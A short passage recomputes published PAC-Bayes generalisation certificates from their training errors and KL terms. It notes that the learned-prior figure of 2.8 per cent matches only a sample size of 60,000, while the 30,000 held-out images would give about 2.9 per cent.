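Readers can also check a certificate by recomputing it from the other published figures. For the data-free prior, a training error of 9.51 per cent and a KL term of 0.1383 nats per image give 31.6 per cent, as published. For the learned prior, a training error of 2.04 per cent and a KL term of 0.0010 nats per image give the published 2.8 per cent only if n is 60,000. Only 30,000 images were left for the certificate, and using that number with a correction for the 1,260 settings gives about 2.9 per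 cent.
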